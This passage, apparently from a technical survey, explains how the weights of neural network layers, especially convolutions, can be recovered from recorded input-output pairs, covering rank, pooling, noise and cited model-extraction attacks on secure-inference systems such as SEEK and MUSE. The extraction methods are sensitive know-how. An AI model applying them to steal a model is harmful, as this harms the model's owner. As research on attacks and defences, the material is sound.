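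Patches from real images, unlike those from a perfect ramp, usually differ a little in every direction, so the matrix can have full rank while some singular values are very small. Ye and colleagues report that gradient descent needs tens or hundreds of steps to get close to the kernel from such data. QR or the SVD avoids the slow convergence, but small errors in the recorded values can still cause large errors in the weights. An observer who can choose among recorded patches should take them from many different images and check the singular values before trusting the solution.

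### Stride, padding and groups

The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, give the width of the output map as

G = (M − F + 2P)/S + 1

for an input of width M, a kernel of width F, P added pixels on each side and a stride of S. When the result is not a whole number, the usual convention is to round it down. For a 32 × 32 input with a 3 × 3 kernel and one pixel of padding, a stride of 1 gives a 32 × 32 map and a stride of 2 gives 16 × 16. The larger stride leaves the unknowns unchanged but gives only a quarter as many equations.

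Zero padding puts known zeros into the patches at the border. The observer puts the same zeros into the patch matrix, so the equations remain exact. If every pixel of an image is 1, all the interior patches are identical, but the four edges and four corners each produce a different pattern of zeros. The resulting nine distinct patches are linearly independent, so this image and an all-black image, whose output is the bias, together determine a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel. Without padding, the observer could recover only the bias and the sum of the nine weights from the same two images. An observer who doesn't know how the layer treats its border can leave out the border rows.

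In a grouped convolution, each output channel uses only the input channels in its group. The observer builds a separate patch matrix for each group, which reduces the unknowns per output channel to k²·C_in/g + 1 for g groups. A depthwise convolution has one group per channel, so a 3 × 3 kernel has ten unknowns. If the observer doesn't know the grouping, a fit over all input channels still works when the full patch matrix has full rank, and the weights between different groups come out as zero. A 1 × 1 convolution is a dense layer applied separately at every pixel, so each row of its patch matrix contains one pixel's channel values.

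### Normalization and pooling before the output

Batch normalization merges with a convolution as it does with a dense layer, so the observer recovers the merged kernel and bias.

Average pooling, which replaces each small window of outputs with its mean, is also linear, so the observer can average the corresponding rows of the patch matrix and keep the same unknowns. With non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows, every four equations become one. In the example, the mean of the four outputs is 8. The averaged row is (3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5, 11.5, 12.5, 13.5, 1), and the hidden kernel gives 3.5 + 17 − 13.5 + 1 = 8. This method fails if there is a ReLU between the convolution and the pooling, because the observer cannot tell from the mean how many negative values the ReLU replaced.

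Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so for each pooled value the observer knows that one of four equations holds, but not which one. For a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel, trying every combination for ten pooled values means solving 4¹⁰ (about a million) small systems and testing the solutions on further data. With 577 unknowns, there would be 4⁵⁷⁷ combinations, far too many to try.

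Attackers who can choose inputs have better methods. In Chen and Fan's attack, the client can shift hidden activations, so it adds a large negative number to every value entering the pooling step except the target. This makes the target the largest value in every window that contains it. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that instead look for inputs at which two positions in a window tie. At a tie, the kernel gives the same weighted sum on both patches, so the dot product of the weights and the difference between the patches is zero. Each tie therefore gives one linear equation in the weights. The bias cancels, and the ties alone don't determine the overall scale of the kernel.

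### An unknown kernel size

An observer who doesn't know the kernel size can guess a larger one. If the true kernel is 3 × 3 and the observer fits a 5 × 5 kernel centred on the same pixel, the 16 outer weights for each channel should come out as zero. With 64 input channels, the larger kernel raises the number of unknowns from 577 to 1,601, so the 1,024 equations from one image with a 32 × 32 map are no longer enough. If the larger patch matrix doesn't have full rank, many kernels fit equally well, and the solver may return one with nonzero outer weights. If the guess is too small, no choice of weights can reproduce the effect of the missing pixels, and the prediction errors remain large on held-out data.

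An observer who can change a single input pixel can also find the kernel's extent by checking which outputs change. With stride 1 and no zero weights, changing one interior pixel alters a k × k block of outputs.

Liu and colleagues use the same geometry when they can query only the whole network. Existing attacks recover individual rows of the convolution's dense matrix, up to scale. When an interior row is arranged as an image, its nonzero entries lie in a k × k box, and the distances between such boxes are multiples of the stride. Boxes cut off at the border indicate zero padding. Max pooling produces differences between two rows, and the nonzero entries of each difference cover two boxes. Average pooling spreads the weights evenly over a window. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every model they tested, but they assumed that they could query arbitrary inputs and that the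 network used 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU activations throughout.

### Circular padding and frequencies

With circular padding, a kernel that passes one edge of the map continues at the opposite edge. In the matrix at the start of this section, this replaces the zeros in two corners with a and c. Each row is now the previous row shifted one place, with the last entry moved to the front. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, then turns the convolution into separate multiplications.

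For example, a layer with the one-dimensional kernel (1, 2) and circular padding maps the input (2, 5, 4, 3) to (12, 13, 10, 7). The inputs add up to 14 and the outputs to 42, so at frequency zero the layer multiplies by 3, which is the sum of the two weights. With alternating signs, the inputs add up to 2 − 5 + 4 − 3 = −2 and the outputs to 12 − 13 + 10 − 7 = 2, so at the highest frequency the layer multiplies by −1, which is the first weight minus the second. Solving w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ − w₂ = −1 gives the kernel (1, 2).

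Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended this to two dimensions and many channels. Leaving out the bias, which affects only frequency zero, the layer's action at each frequency (u, v) is

ŷ(u, v) = P(u, v) x̂(u, v)

where x̂ and ŷ list the Fourier coefficients of the input and output channels, and P is a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 map, 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 replace the dense matrix with its 4.3 billion entries. Sedghi and colleagues used them to compute the layer's singular values.

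Solving for each P separately would take at least 64 images, because each image supplies only one input vector per frequency. Solving with the patch matrix takes fewer because it uses the constraint that a single small kernel determines all 1,024 matrices. The frequency view makes it easier to see which information is missing. If the input had been (2, 5, 4, 1), its alternating sum would be zero, and so would the output's, leaving the multiplier at that frequency unknown. Smooth images have little content at high frequencies, so they provide little information about how the layer responds there.

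Most practical layers use zero padding or none, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the Fourier method does not hold exactly for zero padding. Sedghi and colleagues treat circular padding as an approximation to these layers, but an observer who wants exact weights can't ignore errors at the border. Surrounding the input with zeros would prevent values from wrapping around, but the Fourier transform would then also need outputs from beyond the edge of the map, which the layer doesn't compute. The patch matrix method doesn't need those outputs.

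### SEEK's procedure for convolutions

The client in SEEK cannot read activations, so it must find each one by shifting it until a tie between two classes breaks. Chen and Fan use the repetition in a convolution to make this search more accurate. When the layer's input is zero everywhere, every position in an output channel equals that channel's bias. The client shifts all these positions together, which changes the final scores more than shifting one would.

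To find the weights of a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 1, the client puts the same number Δ at every third row and every third column of one input channel, and zeros everywhere else. Away from the border, each 3 × 3 window then contains exactly one nonzero number, so each output is

y = Δ·w + b

for one of the nine weights. Each weight appears at about a ninth of the positions, or roughly 114 times on a 32 × 32 map, and the client again shifts all the copies together. After finding y, it subtracts the bias and divides by Δ. Chen and Fan set Δ to the square root of a quarter of the number of weights per output channel, which is 12 for 64 input channels.

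The client still has to search once for each weight and each bias, or 36,928 times for a layer with 64 channels in and out. In the ResNet-18 test, the errors in the weights tended to be larger in later layers, except in the last one. Chen and Fan suggest repeating the search from different starting points to reduce these errors.

If the client could read the outputs, the same pattern would reveal all the weights for one input channel in a single inference, and 65 inferences would recover the layer. Even one inference can be enough if the client puts a single 1 in each of the 64 input channels, at positions at least three pixels apart. The responses then fill 64 separate 3 × 3 blocks of the output map, each containing the weights for one input channel plus the bias. The other 448 positions contain only the bias.

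### Measured recoveries

Ponader and colleagues provide the clearest test with stored activation pairs, in work on repairing damaged models. They keep correct inputs and outputs in safe storage and use them to recalculate weights after a memory error or an attack. In one experiment, they replaced all the weights of a layer with random numbers. Doing this to the first convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 46.9% on a network for handwritten digits and to 12.0% on a small network for the CIFAR-10 image set. Solving for the weights restored both networks to 100% of their original accuracy. The layer in the digit network had 676 equations for the 9 weights in each filter, and the layer in the CIFAR-10 network had 1,024 for 27. They handled the biases separately.

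Ponader and colleagues' method did not restore the deeper convolutions, which they attribute to having more unknowns than equations. That fits the last convolutions of the small CIFAR-10 network, which had 64 equations for 1,152 weights per filter, but not the first convolution of a larger CIFAR-10 network, which had 1,024 equations for 75 weights. They had chosen a partial recovery method for that layer to save storage, so the failure doesn't show that the layer was unsolvable. For layers with too few equations, they describe adding pseudorandom inputs and storing the matching outputs, which is equivalent to collecting more images. The successful results are weaker evidence than a comparison of weights would be, because accuracy can recover fully while small rounding errors remain.

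Instead of storing every layer's input, their system can calculate some inputs backwards from the output, using the same equations with the kernel known and the patch unknown. At one position, each output channel gives one equation for the F²·C_in numbers in the patch. Yu, Chou and Chang (2019), in *Distributed Layer-Partitioned Training for Privacy-Preserved Deep Learning*, instead count equations and unknowns over the whole map, where overlapping patches share unknowns. A first layer with three input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 map has 65,536 equations for 3,072 pixel values. An observer who has recovered a kernel may therefore be able to reconstruct inputs they did not record. Pooling can prevent this because it discards information.

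Kim and Lee tested a system with linear-only encryption and compared the recovered values directly with the true ones. On a ResNet-20 image classifier, they recovered the values in all 21 linear layers with zero error, using 5,712 queries. This equals the sum of k²·C_in + 1 over the 21 convolutions of a standard ResNet-20, including two 1 × 1 shortcuts, so each query appears to count as one patch. They also recovered individual layers exactly in eight pretrained convolutional networks of the size used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Because the system shuffles its outputs, they obtained the values in each column of the weight matrix in sorted order, not in their original positions.

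In *MUSE*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) recovered convolutional networks without seeing the intermediate activations. Their attack targets protocols that compute nonlinear layers on secret shares. The client adds a number that makes the value entering a ReLU positive, then subtracts it from the result, so the ReLU has no effect. With the nonlinearities cancelled, the network becomes a system of linear equations. They report that the attack extracts the weights perfectly, with 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack on the whole model. The attack requires the network's final scores, while Chen and Fan's slower method needs only the predicted label.

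## When the inputs do not span the space

The layer with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 3 returns 3 for each of the inputs (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4). These three input-output pairs give three equations in three unknowns, but the equations reduce to b = 3 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 0. The weights (2t, −t) fit for every number t, and the true weights are the case t = 1. The simplest choice, w = (0, 0) with b = 3, fits all three pairs but predicts 3 for the input (1, 0), where the layer returns 5.

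All three inputs lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, where the layer always returns 3. Adding more pairs from this line would not help, because the input matrix X would still have rank 2 instead of 3. The wrong weights would also pass every test on held-out pairs from the line.

### What the pairs determine

Suppose the rows of X span only a subspace S. If a new input, with its 1 appended, lies in S, it is a combination of observed rows, and its output must be the same combination of the observed outputs. The pairs therefore determine the layer's action on S, but not on directions perpendicular to S. Adding any matrix Z that vanishes on S (XZ = 0) to Θ does not change the fit. When X has rank r, this leaves d_in + 1 − r free numbers for each output. These do not usually correspond to individual weights. In the example, there is one free number, but neither w₁ nor w₂ is known.

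Some methods for editing language models use this freedom. *AlphaEdit* (2024) changes facts stored in a model by adding to W a matrix that vanishes on the inputs whose outputs should stay the same.

### The minimum-norm solution

When many solutions fit, standard least-squares software usually returns the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its relation to the true weights follows from splitting each solution into two parts. Let P be the matrix that projects vectors onto S, keeping the part inside S and removing the part perpendicular to it. Any solution Θ′ can then be written as

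Θ′ = PΘ′ + (I − P)Θ′

The second part has no effect on the fit, because every row of X lies in S and so X(I − P) = 0. The first part is the same for all solutions. If Θ′ and Θ both fit, then X(PΘ′ − PΘ) = 0, so the columns of PΘ′ − PΘ are perpendicular to S. They also lie in S, and only the zero vector does both. Since the two parts are perpendicular, their squared sizes add:

‖Θ′‖² = ‖PΘ‖² + ‖(I − P)Θ′‖²

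The total is smallest when the second term is zero, so the minimum-norm solution is PΘ, the true weights projected onto the span of the observed inputs. The observer computes it by taking the SVD X = UΣVᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values, and evaluating VΣ⁻¹UᵀY.

In the example, S contains (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and is perpendicular to (2, −1, 0). The true solution (2, −1, 3) is the sum of (2, −1, 0), which the projection removes, and (0, 0, 3), which it keeps. The case is extreme because the whole weight vector points in the direction that the inputs miss. If the true weights had been (1, 2), the observer would have recovered them exactly from the same three inputs, but could not have known that the answer was right.

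Gradient descent can give a different answer. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) states that it converges to the minimum-norm solution, but this depends on where it starts. As *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains, the starting point determines the component of the weights that the data do not constrain. Starting from zero gives the minimum-norm solution. Starting from w = (1, 1) and b = 0 gives w = (0.4, −0.2) and b = 3, which also fits all three pairs but predicts 3.4 at (1, 0). If runs from different starting points converge to different results, that is a sign that X lacks full rank.

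The observer can check whether a particular prediction is safe. If x̃ is the new input with a 1 appended, the true output minus the minimum-norm prediction is

Θᵀ(I − P)x̃

For the input (1, 0), the part of (1, 0, 1) outside S is (0.8, −0.4, 0), and the error is 2·0.8 + 1·0.4 = 2. The observer cannot compute this error without knowing Θ, but can compute (I − P)x̃, and if this is zero the prediction is correct. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) derives a similar criterion by adding the new input to the data with various assumed outputs and refitting the weights. If the input is mostly inside the span, even a slight change to the assumed output makes the weights much larger, so only one output is plausible. If it is mostly outside, many outputs are about equally plausible and the prediction cannot be trusted.

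### Unvisited and unreachable directions

A direction is unvisited if it is missing from the data only because the observer has not recorded the right inputs. For example, the smooth images gave a patch matrix of rank 4, but images with more detail would raise the rank. Other directions are unreachable, meaning that the preceding layers cannot produce them for any input to the network.

Suppose the layer before the two-input example turns a single number s into (s, 2s). Its output always lies on the line x₂ = 2x₁, and replacing the second layer with a copy that has w = (0, 0) and b = 3 leaves the network's function unchanged, even though the copy lacks the original weights.

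To tell the two cases apart, the observer can keep recording varied inputs and track the rank of X. If the rank rises, some of the missing directions were reachable but had not yet appeared in the data. If it stops rising, the remaining directions may be unreachable, or the data may lack something, such as a language or a type of image. The same caution applies to model editing. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that the editor computes the unused directions once, from a fixed sample.

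An observer who has already recovered the earlier layer can check whether its weights and bias force a ReLU channel to always output zero. Suppose the channel has weights a and bias c, and receives vectors of length at most R. The value entering the ReLU is at most ‖a‖R + c, so the channel always outputs zero if c < −‖a‖R.

The distinction matters only to an observer who has to rely on the inputs the network itself produces. A client that can send any vector to a layer, as in SAFHIRE, can also recover the weights for directions those inputs cannot reach.

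If a network's weights were random, unreachable directions would be rare in many architectures, but training does not pick weights at random. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with nonlinearities such as tanh or the sigmoid. It proves that for almost all weights and almost all sets of inputs, the activations determine every weight and bias once the number of inputs exceeds the width of the widest layer. The proof solves one linear system per layer and shows that each has a unique solution. It does not cover ReLU, where exceptions need not be rare because a channel that is always zero usually stays at zero after small changes to its weights.

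### Fine-tuning and replaced layers

The earlier layers determine which directions are reachable, so changing them can make the missing weights matter. If the owner fine-tunes the preceding layer until it turns s into (s, s) instead of (s, 2s), the original second layer returns 2s − s + 3 = s + 3. The copy, which was exact before the change, still returns 3 and is now wrong for every s except zero.

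*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes using such changes to detect that a model has been altered. Let the columns of V₀ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that were silent in the original model, and let H be the activations after fine-tuning. Its measure is the sum of the squared entries of HV₀, which is zero when the new activations have no component in those directions. For a minimum-norm copy of a bias-free layer, the output errors after fine-tuning are HV₀V₀ᵀΘ, so they can appear only when this measure is above zero. The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how far real fine-tuning moves activations into these directions.

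A copy that computes the same function as the original can still train differently. Suppose the preceding layer turns s into (ps, qs), with p = 1 and q = 2 at the start. The original network returns 2ps − qs + 3, so its output changes by 2s per unit of p and by −s per unit of q. With the copied second layer, the output is 3 for any p and q, so gradient descent on the preceding layer alone would change nothing. A thief who wants to adapt a stolen model, or reuse one of its layers elsewhere, therefore has a reason to recover even the weights that don't affect the model's current outputs.

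An observer who records the wrong inputs can also miss a fine-tuning update. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a language model without damaging its existing knowledge. It starts the LoRA update in the directions with the smallest singular values in the layer's inputs on pre-training data. This is meant to leave outputs on old material almost unchanged, so input-output pairs recorded on such material would contain little information about the update, and the observer would need inputs from the new task.

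### Dead and constant channels

A channel that is zero for every input produces a column of zeros in the next layer's input matrix. The next layer's weights for that channel are then undetermined, and the minimum-norm solution sets them to zero.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead channels in the feed-forward blocks of several language models, using data sets of questions, comments and film reviews. For OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, they counted a channel as dead if it was always exactly zero. The other models use smoother functions that rarely return exactly zero, so for these they counted a channel as dead if its value always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

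| Model (16-bit) | Nonlinearity | Dead in first block | Dead in middle block | Dead in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first block of OPT-6.7B has 16,384 such channels, each feeding 4,096 outputs. About 3,800 of them are dead, so some 15.7 million weights in the next matrix have no effect on the outputs for these data. Phi-2's percentage is similar, but its channels may still vary within the narrow range, so the data may still determine their weights.

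Newer models can have the problem too. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, studied models trained with Muon, an increasingly popular algorithm for updating weights. They found that Muon can give some channels persistently small updates, so that these channels eventually contribute almost nothing. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 feed-forward channels were dead. In Rnj-1, about 5,600 of 524,288 were dead, mostly in the early layers, and at least 99.8% of these were dead on all four data sets, which included web text, code and mathematics. We would expect this consistency if the directions were unreachable. But Dewulf and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they count some channels as dead even when their typical activation is as much as 5% of the layer's median, so the signal may be very weak rather than absent.

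A channel that is usually zero may still respond to some inputs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU models in which over 99% of feed-forward activations were zero, with negligible effect on performance. An observer of such a model has to keep recording until every channel that can respond has done so, in enough different combinations to make the columns linearly independent.

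A channel that is always on can cause a different problem. If its value is 10 for every input, its column in X is ten times the column of ones, and the pairs determine only 10w + b. With a true weight of 0.5 and a true bias of 1, the sum is 6, and the minimum-norm solution gives a weight of about 0.594 and a bias of about 0.059. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found channels with large, nearly constant values at every token in some layers of the models it examined, which included language, vision, protein and genomic models. The weight and bias for such a channel can be separated only by using the small variations in its value.

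### Centring and narrow layers

Layer normalization, used in many transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it. The entries then add up to zero, so adding the same constant to all of an output's weights in the next layer doesn't change that output. For inputs of the form (t, −t), for example, the weights (2, −1) and (3, 0) both give 3t. Subtracting the mean from either pair of weights gives the minimum-norm solution, (1.5, −1.5).

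Centring removes one dimension from the layer's inputs, however wide the layer is. A learned scale and shift after the centring may change which combination of weights is undetermined, but one combination always is. As long as the normalization stays in place, no input can reach the missing direction, so leaving that combination undetermined is harmless. RMSNorm does not centre, so it does not remove a dimension. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, points out that checking for the missing dimension can therefore show whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

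A narrow linear layer can remove many more dimensions. If a layer has k inputs, each output vector is a combination of the k columns of its weight matrix, plus a fixed bias. If the next layer follows without a nonlinearity, its input matrix, including the column of ones, has rank at most k + 1, even if that next layer has thousands of inputs.

Transformers partly avoid this because each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which the next block receives. But *Subspace Networks* (2025) shows that if the output matrices of all earlier blocks map into one small subspace, everything those blocks add to the sum lies in that subspace. Only the token and position embeddings, which enter the sum at the start, can supply directions outside it.

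### Low-rank measurements in language models

Reports that a model's activations have "low rank" often use measures that give less weight to small singular values. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used effective rank. It divides each singular value by their sum to give fractions pₖ, and is defined as

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the same as the ordinary rank. For singular values of 1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 1.36, but the ordinary rank is 2, so two exact equations would still determine two weights.

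Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of about 60% of the full width for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across several model families. They also collected 10 million vectors of each kind from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For the attention output, 74.7% of the singular values were more than 1% of the largest, compared with all of them for the feed-forward output and the residual stream.

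The low figure is less of an obstacle to recovery than it seems. A linear layer, the output projection, produces the attention output, and solving for that layer requires varied inputs, not varied outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low rank to the projection itself, which shrinks some directions. Least squares recovers this shrinking along with the rest of the matrix. The next layer receives the residual stream, whose effective rank is much higher.

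The same applies to the low ranks that *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports for the query, key and value activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which are also outputs of linear layers. The paper uses stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which is even less sensitive to small values. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.1 has rank 2 but a stable rank of 1.01.

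Research on model editing gives more direct evidence about inputs. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that the inputs to the feed-forward layers that editors usually change typically have full rank, so no nonzero matrix maps them all to zero. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating singular values below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero. Its edits therefore change the old outputs slightly, and in tests on Llama-3-8B these changes accumulated over 2,000 edits. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions in a layer of the same model exceeded the threshold, so AlphaEdit treated nearly the whole space as unused, although the inputs had small components there.

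When the input-output pairs are exact, directions where the inputs have small components are as useful for recovering the layer as directions where they have large ones. This no longer holds when the pairs are noisy. In some models, the residual stream also lacks some directions entirely. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's residual stream has an effective width of 757 instead of 768.

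### Curved sets of inputs

A set of inputs can have few dimensions and still span a large space. A circle is one-dimensional, since one angle specifies each point, but no line contains it. Three points on a circle are enough to recover the two-input layer. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) give the outputs 5, 2 and 1. The first and third outputs give b = 3 and w₁ = 2, and the second then gives w₂ = −1.

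Least squares depends only on the linear span of the inputs, so a low intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on a curved set, does not prevent recovery. Nonlinearities create this curvature. A linear layer with 8 inputs and 64 outputs can produce only a flat 8-dimensional set, but after a tanh the set is generally curved and can span all 64 dimensions.

Khilar built a toy network in which the two numbers differ widely. A matrix B turns 8 numbers into a vector x with 64 entries, and a block then computes

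x + W₂ tanh(W₁x)

and normalizes the result. W₁ has 32 rows and 64 columns, and W₂ has 64 rows and 32 columns. The block's outputs span 40 dimensions, while their estimated intrinsic dimension is 7 to 8. A later linear layer that receives these outputs would be determined on 40 of its 64 input directions, not just 8.

W₁ is much less constrained because its inputs have not yet passed through a nonlinearity. They span only 8 of the 64 dimensions, and W₁ can change by any matrix that vanishes on those 8 without affecting the outputs. Each of its 32 rows therefore has 56 free numbers, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights are undetermined. Khilar confirmed this by adding such a matrix with a norm of about 42, which changed the network's outputs by about 10⁻¹⁴, the level of rounding error.

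Khilar's observer sees only the block's output, but even input-output pairs for W₁ would leave the same 1,792 numbers undetermined, because x always lies in the same 8-dimensional subspace. An observer who could also read the 32 tanh channels would, however, recover W₂ completely. The block's output spans 40 dimensions and x contributes at most 8 of them, so the tanh channels must contribute the other 32 and therefore be linearly independent.

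## Noise, rounding and unstable equations

The layer with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 3 returns 3 for the input (0, 0), 5 for (1, 0) and 4.99 for (1, 0.01). The input matrix X has full rank, so these outputs determine the weights exactly. If the observer records the last output as 5.00, the first two equations still give b = 3 and w₁ = 2, but the third becomes 0.01w₂ = 0, so an error of 0.01 in one output changes w₂ from −1 to 0.

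The second input varies by only 0.01 across the three observations. To find w₂, the observer has to divide a difference between two outputs by 0.01, which multiplies any error in that difference by 100.

### From output errors to weight errors

Let E be the matrix of errors in the recorded outputs, so that Y = XΘ + E. Least squares then returns Θ + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the errors in each column of the solution have the covariance matrix

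σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

Each singular value sᵢ of X corresponds to one direction in the space of weights, and the error along that direction has standard deviation σ/sᵢ. In the example, the singular values are about 2.14, 0.66 and 0.0071, so with σ = 0.01 the standard deviations are about 0.005, 0.015 and 1.4. The third direction is almost exactly that of w₂.

The condition number κ, here about 302, limits the relative error. For one output, with true weights θ and recorded outputs that are off by e,

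‖error in θ‖ / ‖θ‖ ≤ κ · ‖e‖ / ‖Xθ‖

The error of 0.01 is 0.13% of the size of the output vector, so the bound allows an error of up to 39% in the weights, and the actual error is 27%. The same rule applies to rounding inside the solver. 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 decimal digits, and about four of them are lost when the condition number is 10,000. With 32-bit arithmetic, only about three digits would remain.

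Poorly determined weights can still predict well. The variance of the predicted output, averaged over the recorded inputs, is σ²(d_in + 1)/N for N pairs, regardless of the singular values. In the example, the wrong weights (2, 0) predict 5.00 instead of 4.99 at (1, 0.01), but 3 instead of 2 at (0, 1). Testing on held-out pairs therefore reveals the error only if some of their inputs vary in the weak direction.

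### Using more pairs

Adding pairs never reduces a singular value of X. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, all the singular values grow roughly in proportion to √N, so quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the errors. Repeating the same inputs works equally well if the noise is different each time.

Better inputs help more than repetition. If the observer replaces (1, 0.01) with (0, 1), the standard deviation of w₂ falls from 1.4 to 0.014. It would take 10,000 recordings of each original input to achieve this by repetition. An observer who can choose inputs can also make them larger, which strengthens the signal without increasing noise of a fixed size.

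Random-matrix theory shows how many pairs are worth collecting. If X has N rows and d columns of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, its extreme singular values are close to √N + √d and √N − √d when the matrix is large. Bai and Yin proved the result for the smallest one in 1993. The condition number is therefore about

(√N + √d) / (√N − √d)

which is 3 when N = 4d. For a square matrix the denominator is zero and the formula fails. Edelman showed in 1988 that the condition number of a square Gaussian matrix is typically a few times d.

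The comparison below is for a bias-free layer with 4,096 inputs. Its last column uses the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ for Gaussian inputs, which is the identity matrix divided by N − d − 1.

| Pairs | Condition number | Standard deviation of a weight's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | about 15,000 (median) | not finite |
| 4,506 | 42 | 0.049σ |
| 8,192 | 5.8 | 0.016σ |
| 16,384 | 3 | 0.009σ |
| 65,536 | 1.7 | 0.004σ |

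The minimum number of pairs is thus a poor choice when there is any noise, and using a tenth more helps a lot. Real activations are correlated, so their condition numbers are higher than these. Li and colleagues, who had to work with nearly identical activation vectors, used 32,768 queries for a model whose widest layer has 2,048 inputs.

More pairs do not help if their selection is biased, as it can be when only the positive outputs of a ReLU are usable. If the noise enters before the ReLU, an output whose true value is zero is usable only when its error is positive. With σ = 0.01, these usable outputs average 0.008 instead of zero, and least squares fits this bias as if it came from the layer. The observer can reduce the bias by first estimating the weights, then keeping only inputs whose predicted outputs are well above zero.

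Attacks that use only a whole network's outputs are more sensitive to noise. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) relies on finding critical points, where a ReLU switches on or off. This requires comparing the network's slopes over very short distances, which again involves dividing small differences by small numbers. With exact outputs and about 3 million queries, the attack copied a 100,000-parameter network so closely that the two networks' outputs differed by at most 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003) on every input.

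### Errors in the recorded inputs

Input errors matter when the layer computes with one vector and the observer records a slightly different one. This could happen if a protected system passes the true activation to the layer but gives the observer a rounded or perturbed copy. It does not normally happen in linear-only encryption, where the client computes each layer's input itself.

Suppose a layer multiplies a single input by 2, the true inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and recording them adds independent noise of variance 0.25. The recorded inputs then have variance 1.25, but the added noise doesn't affect the outputs. Least squares therefore gives a weight close to 2 · 1/1.25 = 1.6. Using more pairs doesn't correct this error, because the estimate converges to 1.6 rather than to the true weight of 2.

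With many inputs, let C be the covariance matrix of the true inputs and τ² the variance of the noise on each one. Least squares converges to

(C + τ²I)⁻¹Cw

This multiplies the component of the weights along each principal direction by c/(c + τ²), where c is the variance of the true inputs in that direction. The weights therefore shrink most along directions where the true inputs vary little. An individual weight can still grow, because a principal direction usually combines several weights.

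Total least squares, which Golub and Van Loan analysed in 1980, corrects this bias by allowing errors on both sides. It looks for the smallest changes to X and Y together that make the equations hold exactly. For one output y, the solution is

θ = (XᵀX − s²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where s is the smallest singular value of X with y added as a further column. If the outputs in the single-weight example also have noise of variance 0.25, then s² divided by the number of pairs approaches 0.25. The estimate becomes 2/(1.25 − 0.25) = 2, which is correct.

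Total least squares requires independent errors of equal variance in the inputs and outputs, or a known ratio of variances so that the observer can rescale them. If the outputs in the same example were exact, it would give about 1.90. The column of ones contains no errors, so the observer should first subtract the means from the inputs and outputs, then calculate the bias afterwards. The true inputs must also vary in every direction. Subtracting s² further weakens the directions in which the inputs vary little, so the corrected weights are more sensitive to random errors than those from ordinary least squares.

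A simpler remedy is to record each input twice, if the observer can. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two recordings. The estimate (X₁ᵀX₂)⁻¹X₁ᵀY converges to the true weights if the errors in X₁ are unrelated to those in X₂ and Y. The observer does not need to know how large the errors are.

### Truncation and ridge regression

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one when a direction is too weak to measure. Truncation discards singular values below a threshold and returns the minimum-norm solution for the rest. Discarding direction i removes an error of variance σ²/sᵢ² but loses the component of the true weights in that direction. Truncating that direction reduces the expected error if the lost component is smaller than σ/sᵢ.

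Ridge regression reduces weak components instead of removing them. It adds a penalty λ‖Θ‖² to the sum of squared errors, and the solution is

Θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares component in direction i by sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ). Components in strong directions hardly change, while those in very weak directions shrink almost to zero.

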